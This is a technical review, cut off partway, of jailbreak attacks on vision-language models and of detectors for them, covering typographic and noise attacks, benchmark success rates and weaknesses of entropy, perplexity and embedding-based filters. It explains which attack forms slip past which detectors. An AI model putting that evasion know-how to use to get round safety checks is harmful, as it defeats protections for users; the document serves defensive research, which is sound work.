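# Detecting Conspicuous Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Models: Detector Design and Robustness

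## Multimodal models, jailbreaks and what makes an attack conspicuous

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about charts. Much of the literature calls them multimodal large language models, a wider term that also covers models with audio or video input. Developers train VLMs to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. In a VLM jailbreak, the image can contain part or all of that request.

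A detector is a procedure that scores an input and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Some jailbreaks leave traces that take fairly little compute to score, such as an image containing only a typed sentence, pixel values that no camera would produce, or an image that has little to do with the accompanying question. Whether such a trace is conspicuous depends on what the detector measures, and what it can measure depends on how a VLM handles an image.

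### From pixels to vectors

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical VLM as a chain of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder, a neural network, turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). The connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, usually an existing text-only system, then writes the answer. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient, gives the same layout for most current models.

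*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Google's Gemma 3. The model's encoder takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each with its own vector. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and multiplying by a learned matrix gives the remaining 256 vectors the same width as the language model's own. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a vector. The 256 "visual tokens" join the text tokens in one sequence, which the model processes layer by layer before it produces an answer one token at a time. The vectors it computes at each layer are its hidden states.

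A filter can look up text tokens because they come from a fixed vocabulary, but a sentence typeset in an image reaches the language model as visual tokens, which are points in a continuous space. A word filter on the typed prompt therefore has no words from the image to match.

### Why refusals learned on text may fail on images

Most VLMs contain a language model that went through safety training before it could take images. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey of 88 works, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) conclude that safety alignment is commonly strongest for text and that images, audio and video give attackers other ways in. Gong and colleagues argue that the connector aligns image vectors with word vectors by meaning, which lets the model understand a picture but doesn't teach it to refuse a request because of what the picture shows. *One Modality to Forget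 Them All* (2026) connects the problem to "mismatched generalization", the failure of safety training to cover everything the model can do.

Adding an image to a harmful request can make a model much more likely to answer it. In *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested six VLMs on 750 harmful instructions, given as text alone, with a blank image, and with a harmful image related to the request. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. For LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in much of this research, ASR was 26 percent with text alone, 54 percent with the blank image and 68 percent with the related image. GPT-4V's ASR barely changed, at 5, 4 and 7 percent respectively.

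It is less clear why a blank image should matter. In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a picture relevant to the question activates the part of the model that aligns images with text, which developers typically train without safety data. With an irrelevant picture, on this account, the language model determines the response and refuses. In their own test, LLaVA-1.5 gave harmful answers to only about 5 percent of questions on illegal activity when the pictures were irrelevant, which fits this account. But a blank picture has no relevance to any question, and Li and colleagues found that it doubled the same model's ASR. The two groups used different questions and different judges of harm, so neither result refutes the other, but relevance is probably not the full explanation.

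Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning a language model to use images makes it more vulnerable to jailbreaks. LLaVA-1.5 with all its parameters retrained reached that 68 percent, against 63 percent for a version with lighter retraining, but a gap this small is weak evidence. On text alone, LLaVA-1.5 was no worse than the language model inside it (26 against 29 percent), so any damage in this model shows mainly when an image is present.

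Two later papers link unsafe answers to distances between vectors. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a larger distance between image vectors and text vectors are more likely to answer harmful prompts unsafely, and that this distance arises in pretraining and persists after fine-tuning. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) compares individual inputs and reports that visual tokens lay further from the model's vectors for unsafe words in successful attacks than in attempts that triggered the model's defences. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that an image can carry a harmful meaning without producing the vectors that trigger a refusal.

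Adding a safety instruction to the prompt also protects better against typed requests than against requests inside an image. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safe in Its Own Words*, tested this on LLaVA-CoT, a VLM that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The instruction cut ASR from 55.6 percent to zero for typed requests, but only from 70.1 to 51.5 percent for requests inside an image. The comparison is imperfect because the typed requests came without an image, and the model doesn't use its multimodal reasoning mode without one.

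Across a wider set of models, attacks succeeded more often on average when the instruction was typed than when it was rendered in an image. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16,320 combinations of request, wording and picture on each of 16 VLMs, half with the instruction typed and half with it rendered in an image. Average ASR was 50.7 percent for typed instructions and 40.6 percent for rendered ones. Misreading explains little of the difference, since the figures are 50.9 and 42.3 percent when cases in which the model misunderstood the request are excluded. Adding a blank image raised ASR by only about two points.

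Models also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Overall ASR ranged from 2.17 percent for GPT-5 to 78.38 percent for GLM-4.6V. The difference in ASR between typed and rendered instructions was under one point for Qwen2.5-VL and about 50 points for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Because the gap between text safety and image safety varies by model, detector builders should measure it on the model they mean to protect.

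### What the attacks look like

A typographic attack puts the request in the image as rendered text and keeps the typed part of the prompt innocuous. Other attacks pair a generated image of the request's subject with a question too vague to be harmful on its own. Optimised pixel noise comes from an algorithm that adjusts pixel values until the model tends to comply. The noise may look like coloured static or be too faint to see. Disguised wording hides the request in the typed text, for example inside a story or code, and does not rely on the image.

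A detector that examines only the image will miss many successful attacks that rely on disguised wording. In *JailBreakV*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that text prompts able to jailbreak a language model were also likely to jailbreak VLMs, whether the accompanying image was blank, random noise or an ordinary photograph. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the attack success rate differed by more than 40 points between the least and most effective wording styles, while adding pictures related to the task raised it by 8 to 13 points.

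Four test sets recur in research on detection:

- FigStep has 500 harmful questions on 10 topics, each rendered as text in an image. Gong and colleagues call the list of questions SafeBench.
- MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. Each comes with a generated scene, an image of rendered text and a combination of the two, which makes 5,040 pairs.
- HADES, from Li and colleagues, has 750 instructions in five scenarios, with images that combine rendered text, generated scenes and optimised noise.
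- JailBreakV-28K, from Luo and colleagues, has 28,000 cases, of which 20,000 are text attacks with an image attached and 8,000 are image attacks.

These datasets are less varied than their sizes suggest. The 20,000 text attacks in JailBreakV-28K are 5,000 prompts, each repeated with four types of image, and its 8,000 image attacks use the methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. A detector that does well on all three sets has therefore been tested on fewer kinds of attack than the three names suggest. Some items are also weak examples of attacks. When Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) screened MM-SafetyBench for their own test set in *MME-Safety*, they discarded cases in which the picture and text together failed to convey the harmful intent, and kept 430 pairs.

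### Stealth depends on the measurement

Whether an attack counts as stealthy depends on how stealth is measured, though researchers often write as if it depended on the attack alone. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, class MM-SafetyBench and HADES as non-stealthy using an entropy-gap detector, which compares how varied the pixel values are in two parts of an image. Shi and colleagues instead grade stealth by meaning, and grade image and text separately. A low-stealth image contains harmful objects and text that states the intent, a medium-stealth image shows something harmful, such as a weapon, without explanatory text, and a high-stealth image is neutral. Low-stealth text contains an open request, medium-stealth text uses euphemism, and high-stealth text is harmless unless read with the image.

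On that scale, HADES combines low-stealth images with high-stealth text, so the attack is easy to detect with a pixel statistic but nearly undetectable with a filter on the typed prompt.

An attack can also be conspicuous to a statistical test but not to a person, or the reverse. Faint optimised noise can shift a measurement of a photograph's pixels while the photograph still looks normal to a person. Any reader would object to a harmful sentence in plain black type, but its pixels can have much the same statistics as any other page of print. How conspicuous an image is also depends on the images the system usually receives, so that page would stand out among holiday photographs but not among scanned invoices.

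An attack is non-stealthy with respect to a given detector when that detector can readily distinguish it from ordinary inputs. Whether an attack counts as non-stealthy can therefore change with a different detector, different traffic, or an adaptive attacker who knows of the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it.

### Harmful request, manipulative form, successful attack

Gong and colleagues give a formal definition of a jailbreak that helps to separate three possible targets of detection. Let $O^q(Q)$ equal 1 if the safety policy forbids a query $Q$. Let $O^r(Q,R)$ equal 1 if a response $R$ satisfies the intention behind $Q$. A jailbreak turns a forbidden query $Q^*$ into an altered query $Q^{\text{jail}}$ such that, for a model $M$,

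$$\Pr[O^r(Q^*, M(Q^{\text{jail}})) = 1] > \Pr[O^r(Q^*, M(Q^*)) = 1].$$

In words, the altered query is more likely than the plain one to get the forbidden answer. The function $O^q$ determines whether the request is harmful. The manipulative form is whatever changed between $Q^*$ and $Q^{\text{jail}}$. The function $O^r$ determines whether the attack succeeded, based on one answer from one model.

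A harmful request, the form of an attack, and success often don't occur together. A harmful question typed outright involves no manipulation. A cake recipe rendered as an image has the form of a typographic attack but contains nothing harmful. An attack can also have both the harmful request and the form and still fail, as about 98% of attempts on GPT-5 did in tests by Wang and colleagues.

Papers nevertheless conflate them. Kao and colleagues define a function for whether a *query* is prohibited, but then describe evaluating it by examining the model's *response*, for instance by searching for stock refusal phrases. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish more carefully between safe inputs, unsafe inputs (harmful questions that nobody has disguised) and attacked inputs. But their detector measures departures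 from the pattern of safe inputs, so a high score can indicate either an unsafe input or an attacked one.

MM-SafetyBench also includes many questions that LLaVA-1.5 answers without an attack. In five of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, which cover politics and legal, financial or health advice, the model answered at least 79 percent of the questions when they were posed as plain text. In each of the other eight, neither of the two model sizes tested answered more than 33 percent. An attack has little refusal to overcome in the first five scenarios, so its success there is weak evidence that it works.

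Anyone who builds or evaluates a detector has to decide what it should detect, because that determines what counts as an error. Flagging the rendered cake recipe is correct if the target is manipulative form, but a false positive if the target is harmful requests.

### Where a detector can sit

A detector placed before the model needs only the input. It might compute a statistic of the image, measure how improbable the text is, or pass both to a guard model, which is a separate model trained or prompted to judge whether an input or answer is unsafe. Anyone who controls the traffic can install such a detector, including a company that rents the model, and it can block an input before the VLM processes it. It can assess the request and its form, but it can't observe whether the attack would have worked.

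A detector inside the model uses hidden states or gradients, which measure how a chosen output would shift if the model's parameters changed slightly. This requires access to the running model's internals, which the provider and anyone hosting a model with downloadable weights have, but an ordinary customer of a commercial service does not. Liang and colleagues divide existing detectors into methods that use only the VLM's inputs and outputs and methods that use activations or gradients. Comparisons between the two groups need care, because someone without access to hidden states can't use a method that relies on them, even if it performs better.

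An output-side detector checks the model's answer. Kao and colleagues mention a design in which a second language model monitors the primary model's output and filters harmful content. Only the answer shows directly whether an attack succeeded, and disguising the request matters less at this stage because the harmful content has to appear in the answer. However, the operator has to spend compute generating the answer, and must either withhold it until the check is done or accept that the user may see part of it first. A check on the answer alone also can't distinguish a jailbreak from harmful content the model produced without being attacked.

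Some detectors combine positions, for example by comparing the input with the answer, and an operator can run several at once.

### The basic measures

Suppose a tester runs a detector on 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, and lets the VLM answer every attack, flagged or not, to learn which ones work. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
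| Attacks that draw a harmful answer | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Attacks that fail | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Benign inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here (36 + 54) / 100, or 90 percent. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags, here 50 / 1,000, or 5 percent. Lowering the detector's threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

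AUROC lets us compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. For example, 100 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs make 100,000 pairs. If the attack has the higher score in 97,000 of them, AUROC is 0.97.

Computing AUROC requires the scores themselves, but the table does give a range. Each of the 90 flagged attacks must score higher than each of the 950 benign inputs that passed, so at least 85,500 of the 100,000 pairs are ranked correctly. Each of the 10 missed attacks must score lower than each of the 50 flagged benign inputs, so at least 500 pairs are ranked incorrectly. AUROC could therefore be anything from 0.855 to 0.995. A high AUROC also does not determine the TPR at the FPR an operator can tolerate.

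ASR, here 40 percent, describes the attack and the model but not the detector. The evasion success rate is the share of attempts that both draw a harmful answer and escape the detector, here 4 percent. Multiplying the ASR by the share of attacks missed also gives 4 percent, but only because this detector catches successful and failed attacks at the same rate, nine in ten. If the ten missed attacks had all been successful ones, the evasion success rate would be 10 percent, with the same TPR and ASR. A tester therefore has to record, for each attempt, both whether the model gave a harmful answer and whether the detector caught the attack.

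ASR also depends on which judge decides whether an answer is harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 score answers from 1 to 5 and counted 4 and above as success. Li and colleagues used a smaller model that returns true or false, and Kao and colleagues used a language model's score between 0 and 1 with a threshold of 0.5. For the HADES attack, Li and colleagues report an ASR of 71.6 percent against Google's Gemini Pro Vision, while Kao and colleagues report 25 percent against Gemini with the service's content blocking at a medium level. The judge differed, and the model version and the blocking may have too, so we can't tell from these figures whether the attack had weakened.

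## Detecting attacks from the statistics of the image or text

The simplest detectors placed before the model compute a single number from the image or the typed prompt, without considering its meaning. For an image, the number can measure how much the pixel values vary. For text, it is usually perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the prompt.

Kao and colleagues presented their Intra-Entropy Gap (IEG) detector at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning in December 2025. It relies on the idea that many attacks alter only part of an image, for instance by adding rendered text or an artificial texture, which gives that part a different mix of pixel values from the rest.

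### Computing the entropy gap

IEG treats an image as a set of pixels with intensities from 0 (black) to 255 (white). It works as follows:

1. Split the image into two parts, $R_1$ and $R_2$, that cover it without overlapping.
2. Compute the entropy of the pixel intensities in each part.
3. Subtract one entropy from the other to get the gap, $\Delta E = E(R_1) - E(R_2)$.
4. Repeat with other splits and keep the gap that is furthest from zero.
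5. Feed that gap to a logistic regression, which converts it into a probability that the image is an attack.

The entropy of a part $R$ is

$$E(R) = -\sum_{x=0}^{255} P_R(x)\,\log_2 P_R(x),$$

where $P_R(x)$ is the share of pixels in $R$ that have intensity $x$. It is 0 bits if every pixel has the same intensity and 8 bits if all 256 intensities are equally common.

Suppose the top half of an image contains four equally common intensities. Each has a share of 1/4, and $\log_2(1/4)$ is −2, so the entropy is 4 × 1/4 × 2, or 2 bits. If the bottom half contains 64 equally common intensities, its entropy is 6 bits, and a horizontal split gives a gap of 4 bits. A vertical split would give each side the same mixture of plain and busy pixels, so the gap would be zero. The detector therefore has to try several splits.

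Because the logistic regression has only one feature, the gap, it can only fit a threshold and a curve around that threshold. It can't learn that a large gap is normal in one kind of picture and suspicious in another.

The general algorithm uses random splits. Kao and colleagues list several ways to draw them, including assigning each pixel to a part at random. That option would defeat the purpose because both parts would be samples of the same picture, with nearly equal entropy in any large image. To save compute, they used a version that divides the image with a straight line, rotated from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 30. If the line passes through the centre, the last position repeats the first, which leaves six different splits.

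The paper defines the gap as an absolute value, but its printed algorithm keeps the sign, so it is unclear which version produced the results. With the sign kept, a picture that scores +4 would score −4 when turned upside down, and a logistic regression would treat the two differently. This could go unnoticed on a test set whose images share a layout. One HADES image shown in the paper has three stacked bands whose entropy falls from top to bottom. Anyone reimplementing the method can avoid the problem by using the absolute value, and can check for it by scoring upside-down copies of the test images.

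### Large gaps in ordinary pictures

A photograph of clear sky over a city can have the same 4-bit gap as the worked example, for instance if the sky has four equally common intensities (2 bits) and the buildings have 64 (6 bits). A real sky shades more gradually, but 8 intensities in the sky and 128 in the buildings (3 and 7 bits) still give a 4-bit gap. A product on a plain background or a face beside a bare wall could also score high.

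Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on how often each pixel intensity occurs. Shuffling the pixels within each half would turn the city into static but wouldn't change the difference in entropy between the halves.

IEG may have the reverse problem with typographic attacks and miss them. An image of pure black text on pure white has only two intensities, so the entropy of any part of it is at most 1 bit, and so is the gap. Letters with smoothed grey edges would score somewhat higher. A page of rendered text, as used in FigStep, may therefore have a smaller gap than a holiday photograph. Kao and colleagues use FigStep as a comparison attack but report no detection score for it. A detector builder who expects such images should test IEG on them before relying on it.

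### How well it separated attacks from photographs

Kao and colleagues tested IEG against 150 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The attack images came from HADES, from five MM-SafetyBench scenarios with more than 150 images each, and from their own set of images made to look natural, which they call stealthiness-aware.

| Attack images | AUROC across five scenarios | Mean AUROC | F1 across five scenarios |
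|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 0.94 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.79 to 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| Stealthiness-aware | 0.45 to 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 to 0.64 |

F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

The HADES result is strong and fits the banded layout described above, since a line between a busy band and a plain one produces a large gap. The MM-SafetyBench results are more mixed, with an AUROC of 0.96 for questions about government decisions and 0.79 for fraud. At 0.79, a benign photograph outranks an attack in about one pair in five. The benchmark uses the same methods to make images for every scenario, so the difference probably comes from what the images show. Kao and colleagues don't separate the benchmark's three image types (generated scenes, rendered text and combinations of the two), which should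 have quite different gaps.

IEG performed close to chance on the stealthiness-aware images. With 150 images in each class, a detector that guessed at random would usually have an AUROC within about 0.07 of 0.5. Four of the five scenarios fall in that range, but the animal scenario, at 0.62, does not. The authors therefore go slightly too far in describing the whole set as indistinguishable from natural photographs. They designed both the detector and the images, so this result shows that attack images with ordinary gaps exist, but not how common they are or what an attacker gives up to make them.

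The benign set limits the conclusions that even the good scores support. ImageNet photographs reasonably represent holiday pictures, but a deployed VLM also receives screenshots, slides, scanned forms and collages, many of which combine plain and busy areas. The test also doesn't establish whether IEG responds to attacks or to any image with text added. Each photograph accounts for 0.67 percentage points of the FPR, so 150 photographs are too few to measure the low rates that a high-traffic service would need.

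### False alarms on noisy images

The main test used clean images. When Kao and colleagues added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, the FPR rose to 88.2 percent. They don't explain the rise, and it isn't obvious from the formula why noise spread over an entire image should widen a gap between its parts.

Their remedy is to filter the image before computing its entropy. The filter estimates how noisy the image is, uses that and the image's size to decide how wide an area to smooth, then applies a Gaussian blur. Filtering cut the FPR to 0.4 percent and added about 50 milliseconds per image on average. The AUROC was 0.966 before filtering and 0.978 after, so detection did not get worse.

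The noise estimate itself looks doubtful, however. It is

$$1.4826 \times \text{median}\,\big|\,x - \text{median}(x)\,\big|,$$

taken over all the pixel values $x$ in the image. Statisticians like this measure because a minority of extreme values barely affects it, but salt-and-pepper noise usually is a minority of extreme values. What the measure picks up instead is contrast in the picture. For example, a perfectly clean image with half its pixels at intensity 50 and half at 200 has a median of 125. Every pixel is 75 away from that, so the estimated noise is 111. The filter may therefore work by smoothing most pictures heavily, whether or not they are noisy. That would be acceptable if detection holds up, but it calls for a test on clean, high-contrast images.

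The reported figures also leave the test set unclear. An FPR of 0.4 percent can't come from the 150 photographs in the main test, because one false alarm in 150 is 0.67 percent. A set of 500 images would fit, with 441 flagged before filtering and 2 after. The paper reports an F1 of 0.987 alongside the AUROC of 0.966. With equal numbers of attacks and benign images, an F1 that high would require an AUROC of at least 0.97, so the two groups must have differed in size. F1 depends on the ratio of attacks to benign images, so these scores are not comparable with the F1 scores in the main test.

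The IEG paper also places Gaussian and Laplacian noise outside the scope of its main test, but it reports false positive rates only for salt-and-pepper noise. Anyone deploying IEG would need to measure the rates for the other two, and for the grain and compression marks in ordinary uploads.

### What the 30-split guarantee proves

The paper includes a theorem about how many splits are enough. If an attack has altered at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the image, then

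$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

random splits are said to detect it with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For an alteration that covers 10 percent of the image and a confidence of 95 percent, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Since $\ln 20$ is about 3, this gives 30 splits.

A random dividing line crosses the altered region with probability at least $\alpha$, so it misses with probability at most $1 - \alpha$. If the $K$ splits are independent, they all miss with probability at most $(1-\alpha)^K$. With 30 splits and $\alpha = 0.1$, this bound is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4 percent.

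The proof correctly bounds the chance that some line crosses the altered region. But the detector flags an image only if the entropy gap exceeds a threshold, and the proof doesn't account for this condition.

Crossing the altered region is neither sufficient nor necessary for a line to produce a large gap. In the earlier example of an image with a plain top half and a busy bottom half, the attack might have altered the entire bottom half. A vertical line would then cross the altered region but yield a gap of zero, while a horizontal line along the boundary between the halves would yield the full 4 bits without crossing the region.

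The theorem also doesn't describe the detector that Kao and colleagues tested, which uses fixed angles instead of independent random splits. Even if the formula applied to that detector's six splits, it would only guarantee that the chance of missing the region is at most $0.9^6$, or 53 percent. The theorem doesn't cover false positives either. Adding splits can only increase the largest gap found in an image, whether the image is a benign photograph or an attack.

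A useful guarantee would need assumptions about how much an attack changes the pixel distribution and how much area it covers. It would also need to account for the gaps found in benign images. Until someone provides such a guarantee, the only evidence for IEG is its test scores.

### Perplexity filters for text

The standard statistical filter for typed prompts uses perplexity. A language model reads the prompt one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. For a prompt $W$ of $n$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$,

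$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text scores low because each word makes the next fairly predictable, while random strings score high. The filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) notes that defences usually compute perplexity with one fixed model so that scores are comparable across prompts.

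Researchers adopted these filters in 2023 in response to attacks in which an algorithm appends a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored about 1,400 such prompts with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Nearly 90 percent had a perplexity above 1,000.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexity ten times higher than the attacks. These were mainly short phrases, especially ones containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The attack prompts were long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length in tokens. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in their test set but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people.

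*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two perplexity filters, one that scores the whole prompt and one that scores it in windows of 10 tokens. Windows help because ordinary tokens can dilute strange ones when the whole prompt gets a single score. In an invented example, a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, followed by 20 strange ones, each with a probability of 1/10,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 69, while a window inside the strange part has a perplexity of 10,000.

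Both filters stopped at least 99 percent of the machine-made attacks on each of five models. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6 percent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 9 percent. These rates depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity, and the windowed filter's ranged from 2.5 percent with ChatGLM to 16 percent with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues judged that rejecting about one benign request in ten would be untenable, and suggested sending high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

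The filter's threshold is the highest perplexity found in a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request on that list passes by design. The filter targets one form of manipulation, the gibberish suffix, and does not measure whether a request is harmful.

### Later tests on fluent prompts

Many jailbreaks read like normal English, and perplexity filters performed poorly in later tests on broader collections of attacks. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia et al., 2025) compared 15 defences, including a GPT-2 perplexity filter with its threshold set in the same way. On the main test set of 1,844 malicious and 9,543 benign prompts, the filter caught 9 percent of the malicious prompts. Its precision, the share of flagged prompts that were malicious, was 15 percent. These figures imply an FPR of about 10 percent, so the filter flagged benign prompts at about the same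 rate as malicious ones.

It did worse on a second group of datasets, with 376 malicious and 10,327 benign prompts. The reported rates imply that it caught one attack and flagged about 15 percent of the benign prompts. A plausible reason is that jailbreaks written by people are often long and fluent, while benign traffic includes the short or odd fragments that Alon and Kamfonas found to score high.

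This doesn't contradict the 2023 results, because gibberish suffixes made up only about 5 percent of the attacks in the pool from which Zizzo and colleagues drew their main test set. The pool also included openly harmful requests that the filter passes by design. But it does show that the filter covers little of the wider range of attacks.

At least one other text statistic that needs little compute doesn't have this weakness. The same benchmark included a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, trained on the words each prompt contains. It caught 62 percent of the malicious prompts in the main test set, and its reported precision implies about 6 false alarms. On the second group of datasets, it caught 40 percent, with about 2 false alarms. The drop suggests it partly learned the vocabulary of its training attacks, but on this evidence it would still be a better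 first filter than perplexity.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, looked only at fluent attacks. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, that rely on devices such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and ran them on six open-weight models with a perplexity filter at five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, although the model gave a harmful answer in 346 of them. Nobody had tailored the prompts to avoid the filter, so an attacker could get past it without knowing it was there.

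The figure of 3,000 overstates the result's precision, because the same 100 prompts recur for every model and threshold. The paper also reports that a separate token-ratio rule filtered another 803 records, but does not clearly explain how that rule relates to the perplexity filter. Pratap and colleagues conclude that no threshold could restore detection without discarding most benign traffic. This is a plausible inference, but they did not run the perplexity filter on benign prompts in this study.

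False alarms have also persisted. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a perplexity filter wrongly flagged 12 percent of benign prompts covering writing, reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's own safeguard and LlamaGuard, a guard model from Meta, each flagged 2 percent.

All of these tests used typed prompts without images. On a VLM, a perplexity filter also misses the words that a typographic attack places in the image. An operator could extract those words with text-recognition software and score them, but the request in the image is often an ordinary English question, and a threshold set the way Jain and colleagues set theirs would let most such questions through. Where gibberish suffixes are the concern, perplexity is still a reasonable trigger for a second check, but not for automatic refusal.

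## Detecting mismatched, unstable or unusual inputs

Entropy and perplexity do not measure what an input means. Other detectors compare the meaning of the image with that of the text, alter the input to see whether the model's answer changes, or measure how much the input differs from ordinary use. None of these methods needs the protected model's hidden states.

Most of them rely on embeddings, which are vectors that an encoder computes for a whole image or sentence, trained so that inputs with related meanings lie close together. CLIP, a pair of encoders from OpenAI, puts images and text in one shared space, so a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a dog". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

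$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### CIDER: similarity that disappears with the noise

*Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) presents CIDER, a detector for optimised pixel noise. CIDER flags images that match the question suspiciously closely, not images unrelated to it. The theory is that optimised noise carries some of the harmful request's meaning into the image, which moves the image's embedding closer to the request.

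The authors checked this with 40 harmful requests, five attack images and five ImageNet photographs. For a given request, the attack images were almost always closer to it than the photographs were. But similarity varied so much between requests that no single cut-off could separate the two groups. CIDER therefore compares each image with a cleaned copy of itself:

1. Embed the text and the image, and compute their cosine similarity.
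2. Run a denoiser, a neural network that removes noise from images, for 350 steps, and embed the result every 50 steps.
3. Subtract each new similarity from the original one.
4. Flag the input if any of these drops exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example, denoising lowers an attack image's similarity to the text from 0.30 to 0.22 and a photograph's from 0.32 to 0.31. A threshold of 0.05 on the drop flags only the attack, although the photograph's similarity was higher before denoising.

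CIDER caught 80 percent of 800 attack pairs and added about one second per input. On LLaVA-1.5, it cut the attack success rate from 60 percent to zero, so the attacks it missed failed anyway. It also caught 94 percent of pairs made with a second method of optimising noise. However, the 800 pairs in the main test combined 160 requests with ready-made attack images, which works out at only five images.

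CIDER's threshold let 95 percent of clean images pass, which suggests an FPR of 5 percent. But CIDER probably refused far more than 5 percent of the questions in MM-Vet, a benchmark of ordinary visual questions that involve recognition, reading text, general knowledge and arithmetic. Refused questions score nothing, and CIDER lowered models' scores on the benchmark by about 30 percent.

The calibration may explain the gap. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using photographs paired with unrelated harmful requests. Most people ask about something the picture shows, so an ordinary image and question start out similar, and denoising can reduce that similarity by removing relevant detail. Questions about foliage, fabric or a distant sign would be especially vulnerable to this. They also tried passing the denoised image to the model instead of refusing, which hardly affected the MM-Vet scores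 but removed much of the protection.

### MirrorCheck: redrawing the image from its description

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu et al., 2024) compares two images instead of an image and a text. The VLM describes the input image, a text-to-image model generates a new image from the description, and an encoder embeds both images. MirrorCheck flags the input if the cosine similarity between the embeddings is below a threshold.

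This design targets attacks that make a model misdescribe what it sees. If altered pixels cause a model to describe a cat as a truck, the new picture shows a truck, so the similarity falls. The design doesn't compare the image directly with its description because encoders like CLIP handle word order and relations between objects poorly.

In one test on such attacks, the average similarity was 0.72 for clean images and 0.41 for attacked ones, but the groups overlapped because clean images ranged from 0.24 to 0.93. The best threshold caught 92 percent of the attacks and flagged 8.5 percent of the clean images. With other models and encoders, the false positive rate was usually between 8 and 25 percent. One encoder failed completely, giving attacked images a higher average similarity than clean ones. This is a good reason to average several encoders, as the paper suggests.

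A jailbreak can succeed even when the VLM describes the image correctly. For example, a VLM can describe a typographic attack as a white page with a sentence on it and still answer the sentence. CIDER has a similar limit because it was designed only for optimised noise. When Liang and colleagues ran both detectors on five jailbreak attacks, the detectors' average AUROCs were between 0.42 and 0.62 on each of three VLMs.

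Many ordinary images would also look different when redrawn. A description of a spreadsheet, a street map or a crowded market leaves out most of the detail, and the text-to-image model has to invent the rest. The problem gets worse if the detector redraws the picture from the model's answer to the user's question, which the published pipeline allows, because an answer such as "yes" or "four" contains almost no information about the image. An operator can avoid this by requesting a separate description. The full process takes about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds with fewer drawing steps and slightly worse detection.

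### JailGuard: checking whether the answer is stable

A jailbreak often depends on precise wording or pixel values, so a small change can break it and turn a harmful answer into a refusal. An ordinary question should draw much the same answer after the same change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, turn this difference into a score:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the input, eight by default. For images, the default alterations are random rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours.
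2. Send every copy to the protected model and collect the answers.
3. Convert each answer into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words.
4. Compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between every pair of answers.
5. Divide each row of similarities by its sum, which gives a distribution $Q_i$ that describes how answer $i$ relates to all the answers.
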